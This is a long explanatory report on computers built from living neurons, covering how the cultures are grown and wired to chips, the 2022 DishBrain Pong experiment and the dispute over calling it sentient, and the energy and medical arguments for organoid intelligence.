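# Moral status and controllability of computers made from living neurons

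## How living neurons are made into a computer

A biological computer processes information using living neurons joined to electronics. The neurons grow in a dish on a chip, which sends them electrical pulses and picks up the pulses they produce. Ordinary software translates between this activity and a task. Researchers and companies have used such devices to play Pong, balance a simulated pole and move a character through the video game Doom. Many of the neurons are human. Since human and animal feeling depends on neurons, the tissue might conceivably come to have experiences that matter morally. It is also unclear how far people can set, check and correct what the tissue does, because nobody specifies its connections the way a programmer writes code.

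The field goes by several names. "Synthetic biological intelligence" usually means neurons working in a loop with a machine. "Organoid intelligence" is a research programme, named in 2023, that aims to compute with small three-dimensional clusters of neural tissue. Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, list eleven related terms and note that the definitions conflict.

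### Where the neurons come from

Early experiments used neurons from the brains of embryonic rats and mice. These work well on a chip, but every batch costs animals their lives, and rodent neurons do not behave quite like human ones. Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, give both facts as reasons for the move to stem cells. (All of them work for Cortical Labs, an Australian company that sells biological computers, or have close ties to it.)

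The newer route starts with a blood or skin sample from an adult. Researchers reprogram some of the cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which keep dividing and can turn into almost any tissue. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) dates the technique to 2006. To get neurons, researchers then imitate the development of an embryo by blocking particular growth signals. The cells become neural stem cells and gather into small rosettes, a flat counterpart of the tube from which an embryo's brain and spinal cord develop. Further chemicals, given at the right dose and on the right days, steer the cells towards becoming the types found in the cortex (the brain's outer layer), the hippocampus (a region important for memory) or the motor system.

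This method produces a mixture of cells that includes glia, which support neurons. A faster method switches on one or two master genes and produces almost entirely one cell type. Kagan and colleagues caution that such a population may not reproduce the activity of a mixed network.

Preparing the neurons takes months. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a joint project of Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) froze cortical neurons after 30 days of development and hippocampal neurons after 40. For their mixed cultures, they thawed the cells, put 100,000 of each kind on a chip and waited another 60 days before testing. During that wait, they kept the cells at 37°C in nutrient fluid and replaced half of the fluid three times a week.

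### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

In a flat neural culture, loose neurons settle on the chip, grow fibres and connect with their neighbours. The layer has little anatomical structure unless researchers guide its growth with silicone walls or a patterned coating.

A neural organoid grows from stem cells in three dimensions. As the cells divide and specialise, they organise themselves into a cluster, repeating some of the steps by which an embryo's brain forms. Different methods produce organoids that resemble the cortex, the midbrain or the cerebellum. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Organoids*, stress that the resemblance is to a brain in early development. Organoids lack the extensive wiring of a mature brain, and the electrical activity that one laboratory records is often hard to reproduce in another.

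An assembloid is two or more organoids placed together so that their neurons connect. Researchers can join a cortex-like organoid to one that resembles the striatum, a deeper brain region involved in movement, and study the circuit that forms between them.

Organoids have no working blood supply, and this limits their size. Oxygen has to soak in from the surface, and the cells on the way use it up. For a ball of tissue that consumes oxygen evenly, the largest radius at which the centre still gets any is

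R = √(6DC/M)

where D is the rate at which oxygen diffuses through the tissue, C its concentration at the surface and M the rate at which the tissue consumes it. With values typical of adult human cortex, in fluid open to the air, R comes out near 0.3 millimetres. Immature tissue consumes less, so organoids can reach a few millimetres across, but often with a dead core. The square root makes growth expensive, since doubling the radius takes four times the oxygen at the surface. Wang and colleagues describe two partial remedies. Pumping fluid through fine channels around the organoid helps to keep the core alive, and growing slices at the boundary between air and liquid improves survival.

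### How a chip exchanges signals with tissue

The electrode array forms the floor of the dish. When a neuron fires, charged atoms flow across its membrane, and the voltage in the fluid just outside shifts for about a millisecond. A nearby electrode detects the shift, and software marks a "spike" if the voltage is far enough from the background noise. DeMarse and Dockendorf, in *Adaptive Flight Control With Living Neuronal Networks on Microelectrode Arrays*, set this threshold at five standard deviations of the noise, on 60 channels sampled 25,000 times a second.

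To stimulate the neurons, an electrode delivers a brief current that makes some of those around it fire, and their signals travel on through the network. Stimulation worked best for Zhou and colleagues at 2.5 microamperes, with a pulse width of 40 or 80 millionths of a second. Each pulse has a negative phase and a matching positive one, because leftover charge can damage the electrode.

This gives only a coarse view of the neurons' activity. In the mixed cultures, 60 electrodes served 200,000 neurons, or about 3,300 each, and an electrode of this type picks up only the general activity of the cells around it. Denser chips can place several electrodes under a single neuron, but Kagan and colleagues point out that they produce so much data that it is very hard to handle in a live loop. Flat chips also touch only the underside of an organoid, so engineers are working on needles, shells and meshes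 to reach the rest. Electricity remains the usual way to send signals to neurons, but light can also drive neurons that carry an added light-sensitive protein, and some platforms dispense drugs or neurotransmitters.

### One turn of the loop

Zhou and colleagues set their cultures a simple task in which a simulated agent on a six-by-six grid has to find food by its odour. At each step the agent can go forward, turn left or turn right.

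Encoding turns the state of the game into pulses. The odour sensor has three values: −1 when the smell is strongest to the left, 0 when it is strongest ahead, and +1 when it is strongest to the right or behind. Software converts this value linearly into a pulse rate. If the scale runs from 4 to 40 pulses a second, "left" becomes 4, "ahead" becomes 22 and "right or behind" becomes 40. In the later layout, a patch of electrodes in the middle of the chip delivers the pulses, all at the same rate.

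The biological response comes next. Neurons near the patch fire, and activity spreads along whatever connections exist at that moment.

To decode the neurons' activity, the software counts spikes in three other regions of the chip, one for each possible move. It adjusts each count for that region's spontaneous activity and makes the move whose region has the highest adjusted count.

After each move, the electrodes give the culture feedback. If the agent has reached the food or come closer to the smell, they deliver five regular bursts at 100 pulses a second. Otherwise they deliver pulses at irregular times and places. At the faster of the good settings, sensing takes two seconds and feedback takes another four before the cycle repeats. The regular bursts are meant to strengthen the pathways that were just active, while the irregular pulses are meant to disrupt them so that the network settles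 into another pattern. "Food" and "reward" are only terms in the game, and the culture gets the same nutrient fluid whatever its score.

Zhou and colleagues write the path from input to action in a compact form:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the information from the task, e the encoder, b the tissue's response, d the decoder and y the resulting action. The encoder and decoder are ordinary software, and in this experiment they stayed fixed throughout each trial. Only the tissue is alive, and its response changes with use. With a time index for this change, the formula becomes y = d(bₜ(e(x))), where bₜ₊₁ depends on bₜ, the tissue's own activity and the feedback. Such lasting change is called plasticity, and some of it occurs even without stimulation.

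If e and d stay fixed and the agent still improves by more than chance, the improvement has to come from b, which is why researchers fix them. Nobody can write b down, because it is the physical condition of many thousands of cells, whereas the corresponding part of a software network is a list of numbers that an engineer can copy, inspect and restore. Zhou and colleagues call the parameters they assign to b a "mathematical proxy". In a hybrid system, a software learning algorithm adjusts the encoding, decoding or feedback while the tissue is also changing, so it is harder to tell whether a better score comes from the software or the tissue.

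### Closed loops and reservoirs

The set-up just described is a closed loop, because what the tissue does changes what it receives next. Reservoir computing usually has no such feedback. Researchers feed a signal into the tissue, record the response and train a simple program to interpret it. A common comparison is with a pond into which someone has thrown two pebbles. An observer can work out from the ripples where each pebble fell, though the pond has learned nothing. In the formula, b is a ready-made transformation and researchers train only d, often by plain linear regression.

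Kagan and colleagues state that the neurons in this setup do not learn to link an input with a wanted response, and that all the learning happens in the external program. The living tissue still changes over time, but nothing steers those changes towards the task. A report that an organoid "recognises" speech may therefore describe a program that has learned to interpret the activity of an untrained organoid.

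A closed loop does not guarantee learning. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* describes an obstacle-avoiding robot from Kevin Warwick's group. The group looked for a pair of electrodes where a pulse at the first already produced a dependable response at the second. They then set up the robot so that an obstacle triggered a pulse at the first electrode, and activity at the second turned the robot. The robot avoided obstacles using a connection that existed before the loop was closed.

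### Size and lifespan

Chip cultures contain far fewer neurons than brains do. DeMarse and Dockendorf used about 25,000 rat cells, and Zhou and colleagues used 200,000 human neurons in their mixed cultures. Zhou's team ran its cultures on the CL1, a Cortical Labs unit, but a survey by Schottlender and colleagues says the CL1 holds about eight million neurons, forty times as many. Unless the survey refers to a denser preparation, the smaller figure is more trustworthy, because Zhou's team put the cells on the chip and mature neurons do not divide, so the count would not have grown. The same survey gives a range of 10,000 to a million neurons for the small balls of tissue to which the company FinalSpark sells remote access.

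A honeybee's brain has roughly a million neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 430,000 times as many as a 200,000-neuron chip. The largest FinalSpark clusters have about as many neurons as a bee's brain, but they have nothing like its anatomy, and no eyes, antennae or body attached.

The cultures are also short-lived. Schottlender and colleagues report that a CL1 culture lasts up to six months and FinalSpark's tissue two to twelve weeks. Kagan and colleagues say that cells taken directly from rodents last months at most, and more typically weeks. But Potter, DeMarse and colleagues (2004) reported in *HYBROTS* that they had kept rodent cultures alive for over two years in sealed chambers that let gas through but kept microbes out and water in. The shorter lifespans therefore seem to result from ordinary laboratory practice rather than a biological limit.

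### Rat neurons, robots and a flight simulator

Researchers first connected living neurons to a robot in 2000, when they linked cells from a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a small mobile machine. A year later Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom published a way to train networks of rat cortical neurons. *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, a later paper on the same principle, describes a repeated cycle of stimulating one part of the network and stopping as soon as the desired response appears. In Shahaf and Marom's experiments, that response was extra firing by a chosen group of neurons within a 50-millisecond window. It was rare at first but became quick and reliable after repeated cycles.

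This fits the loose definition of learning in *Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks*, which is a change in behaviour that brings growing success at a task set in advance. Other laboratories had trouble repeating it. *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* (Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten, 2010) reports a significant improvement on average, but the method did not seem to work in some experiments.

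Steve Potter and Thomas DeMarse wanted to give cultured neurons a body. In *The Neurally-controlled Artificial Animal* (2002), DeMarse, Wagenaar and Potter connected rat neurons to a small robot in a circular pen and fed its distance readings back to the culture. By 2004 Potter's laboratory in Atlanta also had a culture that moved a drawing arm in Perth, Australia, and another that made one robot follow a second. The robot-following system relied on the fact that cultured networks respond more strongly to the second of two pulses if it comes within 30 milliseconds of the first, and more weakly if it comes 100 to 500 milliseconds after. Software set the gap between pulses according to the robot's distance from its target, then used the size of the response to set how far the robot moved. Potter and colleagues admitted that after five years they had not demonstrated any "cognitive" trait.

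In DeMarse and Dockendorf's flight simulator, living neurons supplied adjustable control weights, but much of the autopilot was in the software. The University of Florida's announcement, *"Brain" In A Dish Acts As Autopilot Living Computer*, made a bolder claim than the technical paper, describing a living "brain" that could fly a simulated plane. DeMarse and Dockendorf assigned one electrode to pitch and one to roll, and used rapid pulses to alter the network's response at each site. The sizes of these changes served as the control weights, which software combined with the plane's current error to move the control surfaces. The simulated F-22 typically stayed within 10 degrees of level. But continued rapid pulses kept increasing the weights until the plane overcorrected and began to rock, so they proposed stopping the pulses once the weights were good.

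### Intelligence, consciousness, sentience and moral status

Words such as "brain" and "learned" can lead readers to conclusions about feeling, so this report distinguishes four terms. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems or reach goals. Consciousness is having experience of any kind, however dim. Sentience, a narrower term, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some neuroscientists use "sentience" to mean only responsiveness to sensory input, which led to much of the dispute over the 2022 Pong experiment known as DishBrain. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. A dog has moral status in this sense if kicking it wrongs the dog itself and not just its owner.

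Intelligence and sentience do not always occur together. A chess program can beat every human player, but hardly anyone thinks it minds losing. A newborn baby cannot play chess, yet it can feel pain, and almost everyone agrees that its pain matters morally. We can also imagine a creature that is conscious but not sentient, one that sees colours and hears tones but finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant.

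Moral status, unlike the other three, concerns how others ought to treat a being. Many philosophers think sentience is enough to confer it. Whether sentience is also required is more contested, since some people think a human embryo, or a patient who will never wake from a coma, still has claims on others. A culture's improvement at Pong is evidence that it learns, but concluding that it feels anything requires a further argument. What people would owe it if it did feel is an ethical question.

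## The Pong experiment and the argument over calling it sentience

In October 2022 a team led by Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, reported that neurons in a dish had got better at Pong, the 1970s arcade game in which a player slides a paddle to meet a bouncing ball. Their paper, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), called the system DishBrain. The team included Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London whose theory of the brain shaped the experiment. The cultures improved only modestly, but the title included the word "sentience", and people debating whether such tissue could matter morally have kept returning to the paper.

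### One rally from start to finish

Each mouse culture started with about 800,000 cells from the cortex of embryos, and each human culture in the main study started with about a million cells grown from stem cells. The cultures sat on an array of about 26,000 electrodes covering eight square millimetres. The software could record from 1,024 electrodes at a time but sent pulses through only eight, all in a part of the chip that the researchers called the sensory area.

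While the ball is in play, its height relative to the paddle determines which of the eight electrodes delivers pulses. The pulse rate rises steadily from four a second when the ball is at the far wall to 40 a second when it reaches the paddle's side. Each pulse is 75 millivolts, a level meant to avoid forcing neurons to fire when they are not ready to.

Meanwhile the software counts spikes in two "motor" regions elsewhere on the chip. Every ten milliseconds it moves the paddle up if one region is more active and down if the other is. Kagan's team chose the layout of these regions in a pilot study, where an algorithm tried six arrangements and favoured those that produced longer rallies, and then used the same layout for every culture. Few cultures fire evenly across the chip, so the software also scales each region's activity against a target of 20 spikes a second. Without this the paddle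 tended to run off to one side. Nothing else in the decoding adapts, so any learning has to happen in the neurons.

When the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together at 100 hertz for a tenth of a second, at the usual 75 millivolts. The ball bounces back and play continues. When the paddle misses, the culture receives four seconds of pulses at random times from random electrodes, at 150 millivolts, which should make neurons fire regardless of their state. All stimulation then stops for another four seconds, and a new ball starts moving in a random direction.

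### How much the cultures improved

Each session lasted 20 minutes. Kagan and colleagues scored it by average rally length (hits per miss) and compared the first five minutes with the remaining fifteen. They ran 138 sessions with human neurons and 101 with mouse neurons. For comparison, they also ran sessions with nutrient fluid and no cells, where some noise picked up by the electrodes still moved the paddle. In "rest" sessions, live neurons moved the paddle but received no stimulation. They also simulated games in which random numbers moved the paddle.

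| | Hits per miss, first 5 min | Hits per miss, last 15 min | Balls missed without a single hit, first 5 min | Balls missed without a single hit, last 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 0.67 | 1.13 | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Mouse neurons | 0.78 | 1.02 | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| Fluid without cells | 0.90 | 0.87 | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| Neurons at rest | 0.77 | 0.82 | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Random paddle | 0.83 | 0.80 | 53.5% | 55.6% |

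Only the stimulated neurons improved significantly. The human cultures went from about two hits for every three misses to about nine for every eight, a 67% rise in the ratio of hits to misses. The mouse cultures' ratio rose by 31%. But the human cultures began well below the dish without cells, and over two fifths of their gain only brought them level with it. By the end, the human cultures were 29% ahead of the dish without cells and the mouse cultures were 17% ahead. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the poor start might reflect some kind of exploration, though the cultures could equally have been controlling the paddle badly.

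The human cultures played poorly, missing almost half of all new balls outright even late in the session. Their share of rallies with more than three hits rose from 4.4% to 10.6%, but this was not statistically significantly different from the 9.3% recorded for the dish without cells. The mouse cultures did better, at 12.2%.

Several checks support the view that something in the neurons changed. The random paddle travelled further than any other and scored no better, so extra movement does not explain the result. Cultures with many long rallies also tended to miss fewer balls outright, which would be unlikely if the paddle had stuck in a lucky corner. The team had also already fixed a serious fault from pilot work, in which the recording system sometimes mistook the stimulation pulses for spikes. This may be why dishes without cells had seemed to perform. The final version ignores the motor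 regions whenever the software sends a pulse.

The 138 sessions with human neurons came from only 11 cultures, but the tests treated each session as a separate observation. Sessions from the same culture are likely to resemble one another, so this tends to make a result look more certain than it is. The researchers did not randomise the experiments and knew which condition they were running, though they hid the labels where possible before the final analysis.

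Kagan and colleagues also found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start over with each session. They note that cortical neurons do not specialise in long-term memory. Their finding that human neurons outperformed mouse neurons deserves similar caution, because the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046) and the two kinds of culture also differed in age and cell number.

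### What happened when the feedback changed

In a further experiment, Kagan's team varied the feedback. Some cultures got the full feedback described above. Others got silence instead of noise after a miss, and no regular burst after a hit. A third group got no feedback, though they still received pulses that encoded the ball's position. When they missed, the software recorded it, but the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Cultures played three sessions a day for three days, 486 sessions in total, and the researchers compared each culture's score with its own rest sessions.

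In the last fifteen minutes, cultures given full feedback scored 43% above rest, those given silence 21%, and those given no feedback 8%. Only the full-feedback group improved significantly during the session. Information about the ball was therefore not enough to produce this improvement, and the consequences of a hit or miss also mattered.

The middle figure, the silent group's 21%, is harder to interpret. In another set of comparisons with rest, human kidney cells, which do not fire, scored 19% higher, and fluid without cells scored 14% higher. A score above rest can therefore arise without neurons, and the silent group's score is close to that of the kidney cells. Kagan and colleagues treat the silent group's result as evidence that cultures learn even from a mild consequence. The evidence that they learn from full feedback is much stronger.

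### The free energy principle

Nothing in the dish resembled food or any other reward. Kagan's team expected the cultures to improve anyway because of the free energy principle, Friston's theory that living systems act and adjust themselves to keep their input predictable.

The theory uses "surprise" in a mathematical sense. The surprise of an input s is

−log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the system's internal model gives to that input. An input with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and an input with a probability of one in a thousand carries about ten. To work out p(s) exactly, a system would have to consider everything that might have caused the input, which is rarely possible. The theory therefore assumes that it minimises a related quantity, the variational free energy:

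F = −log₂ p(s) + D

D measures how far the system's current estimate of the causes is from the best possible estimate. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise, and a system that keeps F low also keeps surprise low. The "beliefs" in this theory are probability distributions, and a neuron can help encode one without knowing anything.

A system can reduce surprise by improving its predictions or by acting so that the predictions come true. The noise in DishBrain was random, so the culture could not learn to predict it and could only avoid it by hitting the ball. Kagan and colleagues therefore predicted that noise after misses would be enough to produce goal-directed play. The theory can also explain the results from the cultures without feedback. Their ball kept moving on a path fixed by its starting direction, so hitting it did not make the input more predictable. For the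 silent group, the silence was completely predictable while it lasted, but the ball then restarted in a random direction, and Kagan and colleagues attribute the group's score to that uncertainty.

The team also looked for signs of surprise in the neurons. They divided the chip into 18 blocks of 50 electrodes and worked out the entropy of the firing in each over windows of 100 milliseconds:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

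Here p is the probability of a spike. Entropy is highest, at one bit, when p is 0.5, and falls to zero when the neurons always fire or never fire. As the theory predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the noise. The rise remained when the team divided entropy by the number of spikes.

This evidence is indirect, because entropy describes how variable the firing is, while surprise depends on a model inside the culture that nobody has measured. The silent condition is a further difficulty, because entropy adjusted for spike count was higher after silence than after noise, yet noise produced more learning. The adjustment itself may explain some of the higher entropy, since entropy per spike, H(p)/p, grows as spikes become rarer, and neurons may well fire less when stimulation stops. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy inside the culture does not mirror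 that of the stimulation, and they call their results supportive but not conclusive.

### A plainer explanation

Ordinary plasticity might produce the same improvement without any tendency to seek predictable input. *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents* describes a well-known plasticity rule. The connection from one neuron to another gets stronger if the first fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the second, and weaker if the first fires just after the second.

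Suppose outside pulses keep making neuron A fire, and neuron B controls an action that stops the pulses. When A fires and then B does, the connection from A to B strengthens. If the pulses had continued, A would soon have fired again, this time just after B, and the connection would have weakened again. Because B's action stopped the pulses, the connection stays stronger. Networks whose connections change this way come to repeat actions that end stimulation and avoid actions that start it. In Pong, a miss starts four seconds of strong pulses, so a network of this kind should drift towards hitting the ball, whether or not the pulses are unpleasant.

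Kagan and colleagues also suggest the mechanism behind the feedback in Zhou's grid task: regular bursts stabilise connections and noise breaks them up. The NESS's *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022), a blog post by the neurologist Steven Novella, gives much the same explanation and compares the network to a simple AI algorithm.

However, noise does not always disrupt a network. In *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008) taught a simulated network to steer an artificial animal into a chosen area and keep it there. According to the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, random background stimulation was crucial to keeping that network stable. It also protected learned patterns in living cultures from the cultures' spontaneous bursts. The effect of random pulses probably depends on their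 strength and timing.

Supporters of the free energy principle can accept all of this, because plasticity could be how a culture reduces surprise, as Kagan and colleagues suggest. But the principle adds to the explanation only if predictability itself matters, and their experiment cannot isolate its effect. The noise after a miss was more random than the burst after a hit, but it also had twice the voltage, lasted 40 times as long and came with a four-second pause. When the paper came out, Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, said in Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* that it was not yet clear whether the neurons had acted to make their surroundings predictable or had responded to some other aspect of the signals.

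A cleaner test would follow each miss with strong pulses in a regular pattern. Cultures should still learn to hit the ball if they avoid stimulation as such, but should learn much less if they avoid only what they cannot predict. A second test would give some cultures the same noise at times unrelated to their play. Kagan and colleagues propose stimulation "decoupled from the environment" as a next step. Shahaf and Marom had earlier trained rat neurons without random noise, only by stopping a stimulus when the right response appeared, which gives some support to the simpler view that cultures avoid stimulation as such.

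### What the paper meant by sentience

Kagan and colleagues define sentience in their introduction as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. For sentient behaviour, they also require a system to learn how the outside world and its internal states affect each other. The system must then infer from its input when to act and what the action will do. They do not mention pain, pleasure or any other kind of experience in the definition.

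Many readers would never have seen this definition. The word "sentience" is in the title but not the abstract, so anyone who read only those two would naturally take it in its ordinary sense. The news agency AFP (2022) referred to "sentient" brain cells in its headline, with the word in quotation marks. Kagan was more careful when speaking to Scientific American, saying that the neurons were far from being a brain and showed no signs of consciousness.

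Outside scientists liked the experiment better than the paper's title. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh called the work "robustly conducted" but unsurprising, since neurons in a brain also change their firing in response to input. She considered these "simple" circuit responses, nothing like science fiction's intelligence in a dish. Novella wrote that the network never thought or felt anything. He also called Pong a metaphor, because a computer could have displayed the same pulses in hundreds of other ways.

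The metaphor argument proves less than it seems to, because a human brain also receives only pulses from the eyes, never a ball, and people still see balls. Novella may be right that the neurons feel nothing, but the Pong results cannot establish this because the researchers did not measure anything known to track feeling.

A stronger reason not to infer feeling from better play is that a gel with no nerve cells also got better at Pong. Strong and colleagues (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a water-rich polymer to a simulated game through an electrode array. Its performance improved as it built up a memory of past stimulation, by 10% according to Cosmos' *Jelly plays Pong and gets better at with practice*. Gel and neurons may work differently, and the neurons improved more, but improvement alone is still poor evidence of feeling. The gel may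 also meet part of the neuron paper's definition of sentience, since its response to input changes with past stimulation.

### Thirty scientists object

In March 2023 *Neuron*, which had published the paper, printed a letter of protest signed by thirty people. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to the paper's central claim that a single layer of cortical neurons can organise itself to "display intelligent and sentient behavior". They wrote that the paper had drawn both favourable press coverage and a widespread negative reaction from scientists, and they defended that reaction as legitimate. Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and the other 28, including Fuat Balci, commented on it and signed.

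The DishBrain team replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They denied that they had tried to oversell the work or create a media buzz. They said they had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary" and had taken it from theoretical biology, where familiar words such as "surprise" and "belief" have narrow technical meanings. They had also added a clear definition of sentience after comments on an earlier draft, which had been public since 2021. They noted that other researchers had counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and that their own use of the word fitted many of them.

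Scientists often give everyday words a technical meaning, and physicists do not mislead anyone by doing this with "work". Redefining "sentience" is riskier because many people believe that a sentient being deserves moral consideration. A reader who misses the technical meaning may conclude that a company is making something that can suffer.

The technical vocabulary is also more closely tied to theories of consciousness than "deflationary" suggests. To support it, Kagan and colleagues cite *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, a paper by Friston and others, and they say that the same approach underlies current collaborations that test theories of consciousness. In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) note that Kagan's team, in a separate commentary, had distinguished sentience from consciousness by pointing to blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they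 cannot see. But Friston and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms have developed a theory of consciousness from the free energy principle. Milford and colleagues argue that anyone who explains DishBrain by that principle should also consider what the theory implies about experience. They think that DishBrain itself may well not be conscious but that a more refined version could be.

Kagan and colleagues conceded that their introduction had left out relevant earlier studies, which they put down to lack of space. The omission matters because they had called their work the first to establish goal-directed behaviour of this kind in a dish. Potter's group had reported learning and goal-directed behaviour in cultured rat neurons in 2008, and the DishBrain paper cites that work, though not for this point. Kagan and colleagues also agreed that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debate, and proposed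 that future papers include glossaries.

### What remains in dispute

The two sides differed little on the question of feeling. Kagan's team did not claim that the cultures had pleasant or unpleasant experiences, and their critics thought the paper had not even justified the word "sentient". The exchange did not settle whether a technical definition is enough reason to use the word in a title.

The word "intelligence" has been easier to defend than "sentience". Kagan defines it as the ability to gather information and apply it in adaptive behaviour in a given environment. The cultures have a little intelligence by that definition, since they used pulses from the chip to improve their score. The results give little support for the word if, as some people expect, an intelligent system must remember a skill the next day or use it in another setting. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency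 in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later study of DishBrain data, uses the more modest term "simple biological intelligence".

In *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024) invited researchers from biology, AI, philosophy and other fields to write shared definitions. They want authors to state whether they use a term empirically, for something measurable, or qualitatively, for a subjective point of view. "Learning" can be empirical because researchers can observe changes in behaviour. "Phenomenal consciousness", what an experience is like from the inside, is usually qualitative because no robust measure of it exists.

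They propose a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Language models would draft the first definitions from the literature. If the experts still disagree about a term, a weighted majority vote would decide.

Such a label might have prevented much of the quarrel over the DishBrain paper, because readers would have known that "sentience" in the empirical sense meant responsiveness. A vote can settle how people use a word, but not whether a culture feels anything. The vote would also carry little weight without the critics' support, and none of the thirty people who signed the 2023 letter is among the proposal's 17 authors.

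## The case for computing with living neurons

Four months after the Pong paper, a group based mostly at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore proposed a much larger programme in *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023), which gave the field its name. The group wants to train three-dimensional brain organoids as computers, because flat layers of neurons like those in DishBrain copy so little of a brain. It hopes to make brain tissue more like a computer, and describes this as the reverse of AI researchers' attempts to make computers more like brains.

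Lena Smirnova and Thomas Hartung, who both work on alternatives to animal testing, lead the effort. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs is one of the 21 authors and holds shares in the company. Hartung receives royalties from a patent on producing brain organoids. Karl Friston, who co-wrote the Pong paper, was one of the article's two peer reviewers.

### What the programme sets out to build

The Johns Hopkins organoids are less than half a millimetre across and hold fewer than 100,000 cells. The target is about ten million cells. Smirnova and colleagues plan to keep the thicker tissue alive by running fine channels of nutrient fluid through it. The channels could also release neurotransmitters at chosen points, giving the organoid chemical as well as electrical input.

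The group is also developing soft shells that fold around an organoid and hold electrodes against its whole surface, an idea borrowed from the caps that record brain waves through the scalp. Needle-like probes could reach the inside. The group estimates that one existing four-shank probe would put about 500 electrodes in contact with a one-millimetre organoid, displace 1.5% of its volume and come within range of about 14% of its cells.

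Training is harder to plan. Engineers train most AI systems by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, but nobody can do this to living tissue. Smirnova and colleagues expect to rely on feedback about results instead, as in DishBrain, and to use machine learning to interpret the recordings.

They also propose a biological check on whether an organoid has the cellular machinery needed for learning. When neurons store a memory, they switch on certain genes soon after they are active. The group wants to adjust the growing conditions until 10–30% of an organoid's neurons switch these genes on in response to informative input, as happens in the parts of the brain that store memories. A seizure, by contrast, can switch them on everywhere. Later steps include joining a brain organoid to a retina-like one and eventually linking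 many organoids in a network.

In 2023 this was almost entirely a plan. Smirnova and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used brain organoids as learning systems, and the closest precedent they could cite was the Pong experiment.

### The argument from energy and data

Efficiency is the programme's main promise. Smirnova and colleagues compare the brain with Frontier, which became the world's most powerful supercomputer in June 2022. Frontier performs about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion arithmetic operations a second, and draws 21 megawatts. They put the brain at roughly one exaflop on 20 watts:

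21,000,000 W / 20 W ≈ 1,000,000

By these figures, a brain does about as much computing with a millionth of the power. Small nervous systems appear just as efficient. A zebrafish larva navigates, hunts prey and avoids predators on 0.1 microwatts.

Brains also seem to need fewer examples than machines to learn a task. People can learn to judge whether two things are the same or different after about ten examples, and honeybees after about a hundred, while machines in a 2018 study still failed after ten million. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, trained on 160,000 games. A person playing five hours a day would need more than 175 years to play that many.

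If a machine needs more power than a person and also more examples, the two differences multiply. Smirnova and colleagues conclude that a machine may use 10¹⁰ times as much energy as a person to learn a new task. They seem to get this figure by comparing a 100-watt human body with a million-watt computing cluster, a factor of 10⁴, and multiplying by a millionfold difference in the number of examples needed.

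In the National Geographic article *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, Agarwal (2025) used these ratios to forecast that biocomputing could cut AI's energy use by "1 million to 10 billion times". Smirnova and colleagues, however, called their comparisons illustrations of the brain's efficiency. They warned that an organoid computer's power needs would be very different, particularly because cell culture takes so much energy.

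Their Go example suggests a far smaller gap. By their own figures, training AlphaGo took about 4 × 10¹⁰ joules, roughly what an active adult's body uses in ten years. Top Go players usually train for at least that long, so AlphaGo and the top players it beat used similar amounts of energy while learning the game.

Some of the evidence is also out of date. Smirnova and colleagues gave driving as a task on which high energy use kept AI from matching people, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Current language models can often learn a simple rule from a few examples, though only after training on enormous amounts of text. A person who needs just ten examples also starts with an evolved brain and years of experience, so a fair comparison would count the earlier learning on both sides.

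### The medical case

More than 55 million people live with dementia, and Smirnova and colleagues cite a projection of over 150 million by 2050. Most trials of new Alzheimer's drugs fail, partly because animals reproduce only some features of the disease. The programme would grow organoids from the cells of people with and without a condition, compare how they develop and learn, and test drugs on them. Smirnova and colleagues also hope to apply this approach to autism and schizophrenia, and to identify chemicals that harm children's cognitive development.

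Medical laboratories already grow organoids from patients' cells, and computing research would add a way to measure learning in them. Tissue that learns would give researchers a more direct test of whether a drug for memory loss preserves memory than tissue that only survives. Even slow learning that doesn't outperform silicon would be useful for this, provided that diseases and drugs change it the way they change a patient's learning.

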